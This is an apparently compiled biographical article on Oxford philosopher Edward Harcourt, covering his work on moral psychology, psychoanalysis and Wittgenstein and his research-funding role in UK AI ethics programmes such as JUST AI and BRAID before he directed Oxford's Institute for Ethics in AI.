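# Edward Harcourt's career in moral philosophy, research funding and AI ethics

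## Who is Edward Harcourt, and what is the institute they direct?

Edward Harcourt is Professor of Philosophy at the University of Oxford, a Fellow of Keble College and Director of the university's Institute for Ethics in AI (the Institute). The Institute is one of the best-known university centres for AI ethics, the study of how people ought to build, use and govern AI systems. Harcourt is a philosopher of mind and morals, not a technologist. Most of Harcourt's published work is on moral psychology, the study of the capacities, emotions and motives involved in being good or bad, and much of it concerns psychoanalysis, mental illness and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's profile page, *Edward Harcourt*, lists 28 selected articles and five shorter pieces, none of which has AI in its title.

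Oxford put its AI ethics centre inside the Faculty of Philosophy, on the view that the philosophical questions about AI come first. If that view is right, Harcourt's decades of work on subjects such as how children acquire a character and the ethics of psychotherapy should be decent preparation for thinking about AI; otherwise, a director with Harcourt's training may have little to add to what computer scientists and lawyers already know.

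### Education and first posts

Harcourt was an undergraduate at Trinity College, Cambridge, and read Philosophy for Part I of the degree and History for Part II. (Cambridge divides its degrees into parts, and students can change subject between them.) Harcourt then took two graduate degrees at Oxford, the BPhil and the DPhil, which is Oxford's name for a doctorate. The University of Oxford's *BPhil in Philosophy* describes the current BPhil as a two-year taught course for people who intend to go on to a doctorate. Students write four essays across at least three areas of philosophy and a thesis of up to 30,000 words, with one-to-one supervision. The university also regards the degree as a basis for teaching, so the course aims at breadth as well as research.

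*Professor Edward Harcourt*, a biography on the Institute for Ethics in AI's website, gives the fullest dated account of Harcourt's career after that. Harcourt was Domus Fellow and Tutor in Philosophy at Lady Margaret Hall, Oxford, from 1993 to 1998, and taught at the University of Kent from 1998 to 2005, first as Lecturer and then as Senior Lecturer. In 2005 Harcourt returned to Oxford as a Fellow of Keble College and has been one ever since.

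In early 2023 Harcourt held a Fellowship by Special Election at Keble, a title that Oxford colleges use for academics they want as members outside the usual tutorial posts. The university consists of several dozen self-governing colleges alongside central faculties and departments, and many academics belong to both. A fellow is a senior member of a college, according to University College, Oxford's *College Fellowship* page. A college and a faculty jointly employ tutorial fellows, who do most of the undergraduate teaching. They teach largely in tutorials, which the Oxford Department of Economics' *The Tutorial Fellowship* describes as sessions with one, two or three students.

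Harcourt has also been Wittgenstein Professor at Innsbruck, in Austria, and a visiting research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. Harcourt has held a visiting appointment at Williams College in Massachusetts and a research fellowship from the Mind Association, a British philosophical society.

### Chair of the Philosophy Faculty

From 2014 to 2018 Harcourt chaired the Board of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, a role roughly equivalent to head of department at other universities. Academics hold the job for a few years and then pass it on. In the Faculty's *Oxford Philosophy 2026* (2026), for example, the outgoing chair, Ursula Coope, introduced Mark Wrathall as the next chair, starting that autumn.

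The chair has real power, but mostly as one member of committees. Oxford's humanities faculties are grouped into a Humanities Division, and their chairs sit on the board that governs it. According to the Oxford Humanities Division's *Governance* page, the board agrees budget targets, approves new courses, handles requests for space and decides whether a faculty may create a post or fill a vacant one. It also approves the appointment of faculty chairs. The chairs of all ten faculties also sit on a planning and resources committee, which oversees money and academic appointments.

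For example, when a philosopher retires, the faculty does not automatically get a replacement. It has to make a case based on academic need, the faculty's priorities, student numbers and how much teaching and research the remaining staff in that area can cover, according to the Oxford Humanities Division's *Academic Appointments* page. A personnel panel considers the request and makes a recommendation to the planning and resources committee, and the divisional board gives final approval. The faculty then runs the recruitment, together with a college if the post is a joint one. These are the current rules, and some details may have differed in Harcourt's time. Still, during four years as chair, Harcourt had to argue for posts and money that historians, linguists and musicians also wanted.

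Harcourt later returned to faculty administration in a narrower role. A list of officers on the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's website, from around the 2023–24 academic year, names Harcourt as Vice-Chair of the Faculty Board for Research Centres, with a term running to autumn 2026.

### Psychiatry and public philosophy

The chairmanship ended in 2018, and Harcourt went on secondment to the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), the UK's public funder of humanities research, until 2022. In October 2022, Harcourt took on two new roles while keeping the post in philosophy.

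One post was a professorship of philosophy in Oxford's Department of Psychiatry. Harcourt leads there on patient and public involvement for the Oxford Health Biomedical Research Centre, a publicly funded mental health research centre. Patient and public involvement means giving patients and other people outside medicine a say in what medical researchers study and how. This is an unusual job for a philosopher, but Harcourt had related experience. An earlier version of the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's profile, also titled *Edward Harcourt*, lists Harcourt as the leader of a project called "Therapeutic Conflicts: Co-Producing Meaning in Mental Health", funded by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Harcourt is also a director of the Oxford Summer Schools in Philosophy and Psychiatry, held every two years.

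At New Year 2023 Harcourt received an MBE, a British state honour, for services to interdisciplinary research. Harcourt told the Oxford Department of Psychiatry that "it is often on the boundaries between disciplines that new ideas are formed". Harcourt's career supports this, having moved from history and philosophy at Cambridge to philosophy and psychiatry at Oxford, and now to philosophy and AI.

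Harcourt's other new role was at the Royal Institute of Philosophy, a London charity that educates the public in philosophy and is unconnected to the Oxford Institute. Harcourt succeeded the writer and philosopher Julian Baggini as Academic Director and still holds the post. Harcourt's first task was to oversee a series of London lectures on the philosophy of language that Baggini had organised. In a statement for the charity, Harcourt argued that many pressing public questions have a philosophical side, and gave four examples: the limits of free speech, the place of social value in decisions about public funding, how people should relate to the natural world, and what to commemorate and how. Harcourt did not include AI among the examples, despite having already dealt with it at the AHRC.

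### How the Institute began

In June 2019 Oxford announced the gift that led to the Institute, £150 million from Stephen Schwarzman, the American chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone. The university's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* called this its largest single donation since the Renaissance. Most of the announcement was about a new building, the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, which would bring together English, history, linguistics, languages, music, philosophy and theology for the first time, with a new library, a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat auditorium. The building would also house a new institute for the ethics of AI, which would be part of the Faculty of Philosophy.

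Some press coverage overstated the Institute's share of the gift. In *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies*, Kirka (2019) reported for the Associated Press that the whole £150 million was for the AI institute. Nigel Shadbolt, the computer scientist who led the planning, corrected this in a November 2019 talk recorded by the University of Oxford (2019). He said the Institute's share was "a significant but a very minority part of that gift", but didn't give a figure. The share would pay for people: a director, five associate professors, postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and visiting fellows, with perhaps 20 or so at the core after about four years. The Institute could therefore start work long before the building was finished.

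Shadbolt also explained why the Institute belonged in a philosophy faculty. By a recent count, he said, the number of AI ethics codes in circulation was in the low hundreds. Many were close copies of one another, and he suspected that a lot of them were virtue signalling. Oxford would instead start from deep philosophical research. His model was medical ethics, and in particular Mary Warnock, the Oxford philosopher whose 1980s work on human fertilisation and embryology led to a system for regulating a technology that had alarmed many people.

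John Tasioulas, the Institute's first Director, acknowledged the limits of the comparison in the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas*. He argued that medical ethics gets thin and bureaucratic when it loses touch with philosophy, which is a reason to keep AI ethics close to philosophy. But Warnock dealt with one technology in one field, while AI is used in law, war, politics and the arts as well as medicine, and nobody can credibly be an ethical expert on all of those. An institute for AI ethics therefore needs people who know particular fields well, and a faculty of philosophers can't supply all of them.

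Schwarzman's donation raises the question of his influence over the Institute, especially because, by Shadbolt's account, his worries about how people might use AI had driven the project. Shadbolt answered that the Institute's advisory board would advise but not set the agenda. Tasioulas pointed out that most of the Institute's members hold established university posts and don't depend on a series of short-term grants, so they can follow the questions that interest them. Both men had an interest in giving a reassuring answer, but permanent posts protect researchers' independence better than a promise does, because researchers who hold them can displease a funder without losing their jobs.

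Harcourt has no documented part in any of this planning. Shadbolt recalled that he was first approached about a year before his November 2019 talk, and that a steering committee began to shape the proposal in January 2019. By then Harcourt had left the faculty chair and was at the AHRC. The committee had two philosophers, Chris Timpson, by then head of the Faculty, and Cécile Fabre. The other members came from computer science, engineering, medical ethics, music and the Oxford Internet Institute. Tasioulas credited Shadbolt with a key role in the founding and did not mention Harcourt. Talks about so large a gift may have begun earlier, while Harcourt was still chair, but no published account says Harcourt took part in them.

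### The first Director and the Institute today

The Institute's first Director was Tasioulas, not Harcourt. Oxford advertised the post in December 2019 on PhilJobs, a philosophy jobs site, under the title *Ethics in AI Institute Director*. The Director would supply the Institute's intellectual vision, oversee its activities and be its public face. Applicants needed a strong publication record relevant to the ethics of AI. Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, had taught at Oxford for 12 years before moving to King's College London to run a centre for politics, philosophy and law. Tasioulas started as Director in October 2020.

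*Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*, on the website of TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, lists a first team of seven, all described as philosophers. Besides the Director, the team had two associate professors of philosophy, Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown; two postdoctoral fellows, Carina Prunkl and Ted Lechterman; and two doctoral students. The Institute launched publicly in February 2021 with a panel on AI in a democratic culture, which is why its own website gives 2021 as its starting date while other accounts give 2019.

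The Institute for Ethics in AI has since grown to about the size that Shadbolt predicted, and it is less purely philosophical than it was. Its 2026 *Institute team* page lists six professors, associate professors and lecturers, including a professor of law and a sociologist who studies families and technology. It also lists six postdoctoral fellows, at least two of whom work mainly on law. Of the eight graduate scholars, three are doing doctorates in philosophy, three in computer science, one in law and one in population health. This mix largely fits Tasioulas's point about fields of expertise.

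The Institute's work covers human rights, the governance of AI, health and social care, family life, and the similarities and differences between human and artificial intelligence. Its researchers also write apps and open-source code, and it runs public events, podcasts and policy papers. People other than Harcourt lead much of this. Caroline Green, the Director of Research, leads the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which connects the Institute's research with people in government, industry and the arts. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who works on reasoning, directs the Institute's Human-Centered AI Lab. Shadbolt is still there as Distinguished Senior Scientist.

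Harcourt became director later, at first on an interim basis. According to the 2019 advertisement, the Director reports to the chair of the Philosophy Faculty Board, a post Harcourt held until 2018. If that arrangement still holds, Harcourt now reports to a successor in that post.

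## What is Harcourt's philosophical work about?

Most of Harcourt's philosophical work is about how human nature, good character and a good life are related. Plato and Aristotle asked whether becoming a good person is also good for that person, and whether it completes our nature or goes against it. Harcourt asks the same questions, but draws on child psychology and psychoanalysis, which most moral philosophers don't use.

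Harcourt explained how this began in Marshall's interview for *3:AM Magazine*, *Wittgenstein's Ethical Enterprise and Related Matters*. In the summer before graduate work at Oxford, Harcourt read Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a George Eliot novel and some psychoanalytic writing, mainly by Charles Rycroft and Donald Winnicott, and they seemed to fit together. On this view, when a life goes well, learning to love and acquiring the virtues are a single process with a happy ending, which Winnicott called "nature's comic opera". Harcourt's "youthful mission" was to show that this was true. By the time of the interview, Harcourt was chairing the Philosophy Faculty and had come to see the view as one "peculiarly optimistic" position among several.

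### Attachment and virtue

Attachment theory, which the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby founded, is about the bond between a child and the people who care for it. Psychologists assess the bond in toddlers by separating them briefly from a carer. As Harcourt explains in *Madness, Badness and Immaturity* (2018), securely attached children of 12 to 18 months get upset when the carer leaves but recover fairly quickly when the carer comes back. Psychologists assess adults by looking at how they talk about their past. Secure adults can discuss their important relationships, including bad ones, openly and with some detachment.

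Harcourt uses attachment theory to address a problem for neo-Aristotelians, who explain good character by what it is for a human being to live and develop well. Aristotle thought that people become virtuous through habits they form from early youth. But small children can't do many of the things that virtuous adults do, so Harcourt thinks neo-Aristotelians urgently need to explain which childhood habits are the right ones. He takes his answer from attachment theory, which holds that the same trait can show itself differently at different ages. An adventurous adult might go on a polar expedition, while an adventurous infant climbs the stairs or tries a new food. Secure attachment likewise shows up as quick recovery from distress in a toddler and as a way of telling one's life story in an adult.

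Harcourt also asks whether ethics can develop from human nature in small, intelligible steps. Natural selection gave us a disposition to form attachments, which family life then shapes. Securely attached people, Harcourt told Marshall, have some "virtues of intimacy", such as warmth towards the people who matter to them and the ability to ask for help. Attachment therefore already links biology to something recognisably ethical.

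It is hard to explain how secure attachment leads to the rest of virtue, because a person can be warm at home and cheat strangers. *Attachment and Character* (2021), a collection of essays by philosophers and psychologists that Harcourt edited, addresses this problem, including in his own chapter, "Two Routes from Secure Attachment to Virtue". Another chapter, "An Aetiology of Recognition", states the difficulty well. A securely attached child learns that close relationships will keep him safe, but that does not obviously lead him to recognise duties to people he has no ties with. The chapter explores the idea that early attachment makes empathy possible and that moral competence depends on empathy. That would help, but it leaves a lot to explain, since many people feel deeply for their own family and very little for anyone else.

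Harcourt cites research in developmental psychology that links secure attachment to cooperation in two-year-olds and to empathy and good classroom behaviour in five-year-olds. Such research can show where a trait comes from, but not that the trait is a virtue. A well-behaved five-year-old may be considerate, or may just be afraid of the teacher. Harcourt's own standard for virtue is also demanding. Courage requires control of fear and a judgment about whether the goal is worth the risk, and no toddler can make that judgment. Developmental psychology can at most make virtue less mysterious by showing that it has ordinary beginnings, which is roughly what Harcourt asks of it.

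Even this assumes that people have stable characters, which some philosophers and psychologists doubt. *Attachment and Character* discusses the question, according to Agenda Bookshop's description of the book.

### Psychoanalysis as part of ethics

Attachment theory appeals to Harcourt partly as a version of psychoanalysis with better evidence behind it. University ethics courses rarely cover psychoanalysis, but Harcourt (2013), in *The Place of Psychoanalysis in the History of Ethics*, argues that it belongs to the history of ethics because it continues the inquiry that Plato and Aristotle started. He is writing about psychoanalytic theory and sets aside the ethics of how analysts treat their patients.

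The argument depends on a sketch of what Harcourt calls the "great tradition". Its members divide the mind into parts, one of which is reason. They think it is good for human beings to develop fully, and they identify full development with a certain relation between the parts of the mind, usually one in which reason is in charge. They also give an account of how people reach this state or fail to. Harcourt doesn't require every member to accept every point, so the tradition can include Plato, Kant and Nietzsche as well as Aristotle.

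Freud fits the sketch, but he is the exception in Harcourt's long history. He too divides the mind into parts and thinks that reason must restrain appetite if a child is to live among other people. But while Aristotle thinks this restraint opens up new pleasures and perfects our nature, Freud thinks we need it to survive and that it leaves us frustrated, because our appetites remain the truest part of us. Later analysts such as Winnicott and Bowlby, whom Harcourt calls "relational", are much closer to Aristotle and belong to the mainstream of this history. They hold that people want relationships for their own sake from the start of life, and that friendship, play and art are real satisfactions rather than substitutes for something more basic. They also explain how reason develops. A parent who can stay calm and make sense of a baby's distress helps the child learn to do the same, and later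 to think about painful experiences instead of shutting them out.

Harcourt blames both psychoanalysts and philosophers for missing the connection between psychoanalysis and ethics. Freud thought of morality as a set of prohibitions, so analysts who studied how people might live well didn't think they were doing ethics. They also wanted to be scientists, free of value judgments. Philosophers enjoyed showing that psychoanalysis wasn't science, Harcourt told Marshall, and then stopped trusting it on any subject.

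Stephen Groarke, replying to the 2018 paper, objected to treating psychoanalysis as part of moral philosophy. Groarke's view, as Harcourt understands it, comes from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, and on that view the two subjects are unrelated. Harcourt's answer, *Psychoanalysis, Moral Philosophy and Developmental Psychology*, compares the great tradition to a map of possible views about human nature and the good life. Groarke had taken Harcourt to place psychoanalysis near Aristotle on the map, but Harcourt claimed only that it is somewhere on the map. Harcourt argues that even the bleak Lacanian view belongs there, because if we are condemned to discontent by desires that can never be fully satisfied, then satisfying them must be a good that we are missing.

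This is a convincing answer to Groarke, and the thesis looks right, but it is modest. If every view about what makes a life go well or badly is on the map, being there isn't much of a distinction. Harcourt more or less accepts this. The 2013 paper leaves open whether the psychoanalysts deserve more attention than the familiar philosophers, and Harcourt told Marshall that philosophers can study these questions properly without reading the psychoanalysts.

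It also leaves Harcourt free to disagree with the optimists. In a popular essay, *Freud was wrong, psychoanalysis is a moral pursuit*, Harcourt uses Aristotle to argue that psychoanalysis and ethics are the same kind of inquiry. In another, *Freud vs Aristotle*, Harcourt argues that civilisation and our instincts are permanently at odds, and that psychoanalysis can only make the conflict easier to see. The two essays are compatible because an ethical inquiry can reach a pessimistic conclusion.

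### Is being mentally healthy the same as being good?

Plato held that virtue is a kind of health and vice a kind of illness. In "'Mental Health' and Human Excellence" (2016), Harcourt approaches this idea through the work of the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Her central claim, as Hacker-Wright (2020) puts it in *Virtues as Perfections of Human Powers*, is that judging people morally is the same kind of judgment as calling a plant or an animal a good or defective one of its kind. Just as an oak needs strong roots, a human being needs certain qualities. Critics reply that we can't derive a list of moral virtues from human needs. According to the abstract of a talk Harcourt gave that year, *Edward Harcourt, Ethics Colloquium* (2016), Foot's approach may still help identify other human excellences, and these may help with Plato's question about virtue and health.

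Harcourt proposes that human excellences come in layers. The lower layers include memory, concentration, language, and the ability to form attachments and to play. Keeping promises is higher up and depends on some of these. The moral virtues are higher still. People can have the lower excellences without the higher ones. In Harcourt's example, slave traders may be perfectly good at keeping their promises to one another. On this view, mental health and moral goodness are both ways of being a good human specimen, but a person can have a lot of the first and very little of the second. Carel's *Virtue without Excellence, Excellence without Health* (2016), a reply published alongside the paper, is the fullest account of the proposal in print by another philosopher.

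Carel, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, accepts the layers but has three objections. The first is that Harcourt compares different lives and neglects the stages within a life. Babbling is excellent in a baby of eight months but not in a child of eight. Second, Carel objects that Harcourt treats physical health as almost a precondition for excellence and says that extremely ill people "can do almost nothing". Carel argues that serious illness calls for courage and patience that healthy people may never need. The third objection extends this argument to other missing capacities. Carel describes a child whose brain was damaged by alcohol before birth and who has a poor memory and little control over her impulses. Every morning she sets off for a school day that she knows will be bewildering, which may take more courage than most people ever show.

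Harcourt can answer the first objection well, because the distinction between traits at different ages already allows for infant excellences. The second is harder to answer. Carel cites studies in which illness lowers people's well-being less than outsiders expect. Carel acknowledges that well-being isn't excellence, so the studies are only indirect evidence, but the examples of courage don't depend on them. The objection has limited bearing on Plato's question, though, because Carel sets mental illness aside as a different case and allows that some severe forms may rule out flourishing.

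*Madness, Badness and Immaturity* discusses a case where health and goodness are harder to separate. Relational analysts place people on a scale from "merged" with others to "separate" from them, and describe narcissists as near the merged end. Harcourt's example is a husband who is sure that his wife would love another golfing holiday. When he tries to work out what she wants, he finds only what he wants himself, and she finds in herself only a wish to carry his clubs. An analyst might call the husband's condition a disorder of the self. Harcourt calls it an ethical failing, because the husband isn't alive to his wife as a separate person with her own thoughts and feelings. The wife has a failing too, since relating well also includes seeing oneself as separate. This judgement of her is less comfortable, as she may simply have given in to years of pressure.

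So Harcourt partly agrees with Plato. He thinks that narcissism is an ethical defect and schizophrenia is not, but he leaves open whether narcissism is also an illness.

Analysts also use the scale from merged to separate to measure maturity, and Harcourt argues that it can't serve both purposes. If the merged state is an illness and babies are born merged, then all babies are born mentally ill. Some analysts have accepted this conclusion, but Harcourt finds it incredible that a baby in the best possible condition should count as ill. If the merged state is instead an ethical failing, then all babies are born bad, which is no more credible. Harcourt denies that normal babies are merged in the relevant sense. They smile back at their mother, take turns making noises with her, and enjoy company even when they gain nothing else from it. They can't yet care about her welfare as an adult could,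 but they already have the infant form of relating to someone else.

Groarke objected to bringing in this kind of evidence from outside psychoanalysis. Harcourt replied that analysts rely on outside knowledge all the time, since they couldn't follow what their patients tell them without knowing, for example, that shops sell things. This seems plainly right, because if babies behave in a way that conflicts with a theory of infancy, it doesn't matter whether an analyst or someone else observed it.

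Part of Harcourt's case is that egotism deserves blame and that it would be absurd to blame a baby. But a narcissistic adult may also be incapable of concern for others. Harcourt acknowledges this objection, but says that a proper answer would be very long and relies instead on the argument about traits at different ages. That argument works for babies, but it doesn't explain why the golfing husband's condition is a vice if he really can't see his wife as a separate person.

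Two later papers by Harcourt listed by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy are closer to psychiatric practice, and so to Harcourt's post in the Department of Psychiatry. "Epistemic Injustice, Children and Mental Illness" (2021) takes its main concept from recent work on the wrong of not taking people seriously as sources of knowledge, for example by disbelieving them out of prejudice. Children with a mental illness are especially exposed to this, since adults may discount them both as children and as patients. "Co-Production is Good, but Other Things are Good Too" (2024), a chapter written with David Crepaz-Keay, is about patients and professionals designing research or services together.

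### Wittgenstein and therapy

Wittgenstein came to think that many philosophical problems arise from confusions about language, and that philosophers should clear up the confusion rather than build a theory. From the early 1930s he compared this approach with psychotherapy. "Our method resembles psychoanalysis in a certain sense", he said in a remark that Read, Hutchinson and Jolley quote in *Therapy*. He thought that a misleading comparison can influence our thinking without our noticing, and becomes harmless once we put it into words.

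Harcourt's chapter "Wittgenstein and Psychoanalysis" (2017) discusses this comparison and Wittgenstein's views on Freud. Wittgenstein called himself a "disciple" of Freud, yet thought Freud was largely wrong about the unconscious. Harcourt tries to reconcile these attitudes in a popular essay, *Wittgenstein vs Freud*, arguing that Wittgenstein distrusted Freud's philosophical understanding of his own theories but was still in some sense a follower.

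Harcourt thinks the comparison with therapy is only symbolic, because even for Wittgenstein philosophical confusion isn't literally an illness. He told Marshall that Wittgenstein saw himself as a fallen creature, and that solving philosophical problems symbolized a kind of redemption for him. For example, Wittgenstein attacked the idea that sensations are private, so that nobody could ever know what another person's sensations are like. On Harcourt's reading, this idea represents the loneliness of a mind cut off from other people, and refuting it symbolically ends the isolation. Harcourt therefore calls Wittgenstein's whole enterprise ethical, even though he thinks Wittgenstein was not working on questions in ethics.

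Harcourt also thinks that other people can use Wittgenstein's arguments while ignoring all this. Someone studying how we know other minds, for example, can learn from them without any sense of being fallen.

Other philosophers take the therapy more seriously. Spiegel (2026), in *Two Types of Philosophical Therapy*, argues that Wittgenstein's idea of therapy changed after he read Freud, probably around 1919. In the early *Tractatus*, readers have to cure themselves by working through the book until they see that its propositions are nonsense. The later work is more like a conversation with a therapist, with diagnosis, treatment and resistance from the patient. Spiegel agrees that Freud treats psychological conflict and Wittgenstein conceptual confusion, so the comparison with Freud is no reason to call confusion an illness. But Spiegel's account does challenge Harcourt's claim that the arguments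 stand on their own. People can accept an argument and still be drawn to the picture it refutes, and if Spiegel is right, the later Wittgenstein was trying to treat that attraction as well.

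## How did Harcourt move from research funding to directing AI ethics at Oxford?

Harcourt came to AI as a funder of research. During his secondment to the AHRC, he was Director of Research, Strategy and Innovation. When Oxford announced the appointment in 2018, the AHRC was about to join UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the UK's seven research councils and two other funding bodies. Harcourt was to help plan the AHRC's research through the move, according to the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Edward Harcourt appointed Director of Research, Strategy and Innovation for AHRC*.

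The post is mainly about strategy. UKRI's *Dr Jaideep Gupte*, a profile of a later holder, describes the job as giving "intellectual leadership" to the council's strategy and stresses relationships across disciplines. The director can press the council to fund a subject and help design a programme on it, but expert panels and programme leaders then choose much of what gets funded. The senior team also seems to have been fairly small in Harcourt's time, since the AHRC appointed seven directors when it replaced him, five of them to new posts, according to Research Professional News. It is therefore hard to say exactly what Harcourt did, and the Institute's descriptions of his AI work at the council are vague.

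### The case for humanities research

Just after the secondment ended, Harcourt (2022) defended public spending on the humanities in *Arts and humanities research has never had greater impact potential*, an essay published in *Times Higher Education* on 31 May 2022.

Many humanities scholars resent having to tell the AHRC what practical difference their research will make, because they think it unfair to demand this of work that is good for its own sake. Harcourt admits to having "sometimes snorted" at the requirement too, but he replies that we barely know what "for its own sake" means. Someone who plays the piano for pleasure may also be improving their well-being, which is a practical reason to play. His better reply is that researchers and funders are answering different questions. Delight in understanding may be why a scholar does the research, but the funder has to explain why taxpayers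 should pay for it instead of for nurses or fuel subsidies.

Harcourt then argues that humanities research does have large practical effects, but that they usually come too slowly for funders to count. In 2020 UKRI asked for proposals on Covid-19, and the AHRC received hundreds. It funded a good number, on subjects such as ethics, law and public health communication. It turned down many others because it couldn't honestly promise a significant effect within a grant's 18 months. Yet Harcourt thinks British culture shaped the country's biggest decisions of the pandemic, such as vaccinating the old and vulnerable first, whereas China started with essential workers. Older ideas have had still larger effects. Harcourt says there would be no AI without Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, the founders of modern logic, and that Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism gave governments cost-benefit analysis.

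These examples show that ideas matter, but they don't help a funder much, because nobody can tell which of today's applicants is the next Frege. A country's ethos can also shape its vaccine policy even if no research project shaped that ethos. Harcourt partly concedes this when he calls the Reformation, another of his examples, "scarcely a research programme".

His more practical answer is the large programmes he helped develop at the AHRC. They bring humanities researchers into work usually left to scientists and engineers, on the view that this helps science funding achieve more. One uses digital methods to study museum and other collections together. Others cover design for net zero, arts and health, heritage science and AI ethics. Most were just starting in 2022, so Harcourt could describe their promise but not their results.

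He also had an idea for a future programme to fund research placing Western culture within a larger global history, for example on the links between medieval Europe and medieval Islam. He thought arguments over the "culture wars" showed that people care about history whether or not it makes them richer or healthier. He also thought that a public funder had to stay even-handed, and that funding this kind of research would allow it to do so.

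### Evidence on AI in public services

The earliest exact date for Harcourt's AI work at the AHRC is in May 2019. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, was then reviewing whether existing rules would be enough as public bodies began to use AI in their decisions. Its chair, Lord Evans, led the review.

The Committee on Standards in Public Life published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* on 10 February 2020. It concluded that the UK did not need a new AI regulator, but that existing regulators had to adapt and public bodies urgently needed guidance on transparency and biased data. It wanted the government to write ethical standards into contracts with AI suppliers, and public bodies to assess how AI systems affect public standards and publish the results. In a poll of 2,016 adults for the review, 69% said they would be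 more comfortable with AI in public decisions if a human always had the final say.

According to the Institute, Harcourt "gave evidence" to the review. The Committee lists him among the people it or its staff met or spoke to individually, and as one of eleven outside participants in a roundtable at Imperial College London on 29 May 2019. The others included lawyers, academics and a senior police officer. Samantha McGregor from the AHRC also attended. Another colleague, Emily Commander, is listed separately in the list of meetings and went to a later roundtable. The AHRC is not on the list of written submissions.

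So the Institute's wording is accurate, but Harcourt gave his evidence orally and was one of many contributors. The Committee held 50 individual meetings and calls, as well as three roundtables, which makes it hard to credit any particular recommendation to him.

### The partnership with the Ada Lovelace Institute

In 2019, the AHRC also began working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies how data and AI affect society. The institute advised the council on how to support the young field of AI ethics (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022).

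Their first large joint project was JUST AI, a network of researchers and practitioners that they announced in February 2020. Research Professional News' *AHRC and Ada Lovelace Institute launch AI ethics network* (2020) named Alison Powell, a media and communications scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE), as its leader. Carly Kind, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, said in Computer Weekly's *Research network for ethical AI launched in the UK* that the network would connect technical research with work on social and ethical values. In its call for a director for the network, Ada had asked for a champion of "humanities-led AI ethics", who would sit on a small steering group with representatives of Ada and the AHRC.

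In August 2020 the network offered £40,000 of AHRC money for projects on racial justice and AI ethics. It received 98 proposals, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI Visiting Fellowship*. This was far more than the pilot could fund, and that October the Ada Lovelace Institute (2020) announced four fellows, with £10,000 each.

The AHRC also funded three research projects at Ada. One, with the BBC, was on the ethics of recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or read next. Another was on AI and genomics, and the third was on research ethics. Ada's involvement in JUST AI ended in 2022, when the network moved to the LSE.

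Harcourt's role in the partnership is less clear than his role in the standards review. The Institute's biography says he "played an early role" in it, while the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director* says only that he "contributed to" it. Ada's history of the collaboration names nobody at the AHRC. An early role would fit the dates, since the advice began about a year into Harcourt's secondment, and a funder would be unlikely to start such a partnership without its director of strategy. But Powell and Ada's staff did the work that followed.

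### BRAID

The partnership with Ada grew into Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), by far the largest AI programme Harcourt was involved in. "Responsible AI" means developing and using AI in ways that address ethical concerns and keep the risk of harm low. BRAID brings the arts and humanities into this work and tries to connect the universities, companies, policymakers and regulators involved.

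The programme was first called Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem. On 25 May 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Programme Director for Enabling a responsible AI ecosystem* (2022) announced that the AHRC had chosen Ada as its partner and was looking for a director. Under the terms in UKRI's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, the director would have £3.5 million over three years, with at least £288,000 a year reserved for Ada. Every applicant had to include Ada in the proposal, and someone from Ada sat on the panel that judged the applicants.

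The AHRC appointed two professors at the University of Edinburgh, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, to run the programme jointly and set its research priorities with Ada. Vallor, a philosopher, was already directing the university's Centre for Technomoral Futures, and Luger works at its Institute for Design Informatics.

Published figures for BRAID's budget vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. The £3.5 million was for the directors and their team. Robotics & Innovation's *Major AI ethics programme launched in UK first* put the whole programme at £8.5 million, which presumably included the money the AHRC had reserved for about 20 research fellowships and five demonstration projects. BRAID has since grown, and the Institute for Design Informatics describes it as a £15.9 million investment running from 2022 to 2028. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, updated in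 October 2026, gives an end date of May 2029.

BRAID has spent £2.2 million of this on ten six-month projects about what responsible AI means in fields such as policing, education and the creative industries. It has awarded 25 fellowships for researchers to work with partners such as Microsoft, the BBC and the schools inspectorate, Ofsted. Three-year demonstration projects began in January 2025, and seven joint projects with American researchers got funding the same year. BRAID also commissioned seven artworks about AI for the Edinburgh festivals in August 2025.

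The Institute's biography says that Harcourt "helped to develop" BRAID, and in the 2022 essay he used the same words about a group of programmes that included AI ethics. His four years at the AHRC were over by 31 May 2022, before applications to direct the programme were due on 26 July, and the winners had until 14 November to start. So he is very unlikely to have had any say in who ran BRAID or which projects it paid for, though he could have influenced its purpose, the case for funding it and the choice of Ada. He deserves some credit for the UK having a programme like this, but most of the credit for what it has done belongs to Vallor, Luger and the researchers they supported.

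### Design research and the MBE

The Institute for Ethics in AI says that Harcourt was "responsible for introducing" design research, which studies how people plan and make products, services and places, as a strategic priority at the AHRC. This is a stronger claim than the one it makes about BRAID, where it says only that he helped. The claim fits with Harcourt's essay, in which he mentions the programme on design for net zero and the value of giving businesses access to the design expertise in universities. But he doesn't say whose idea the priority was, and the claim comes from the institute that was appointing him, so it would be better to have the AHRC confirm it.

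The citation for Harcourt's MBE mentioned only interdisciplinary research, not AI. In the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Professor Edward Harcourt recognised in 2023 New Year Honours*, he said he was glad to be honoured for something that he had been able to support at the AHRC and that still mattered in his own work.

### From the AHRC to the Institute

Harcourt then spent his time on philosophy, psychiatry and the Royal Institute of Philosophy, but kept some connection with AI policy. On 21 March 2024 the Committee on Standards in Public Life held a seminar to revisit the questions in its 2020 report because AI had advanced so much. Harcourt was one of 13 outside participants, this time as an Oxford professor.

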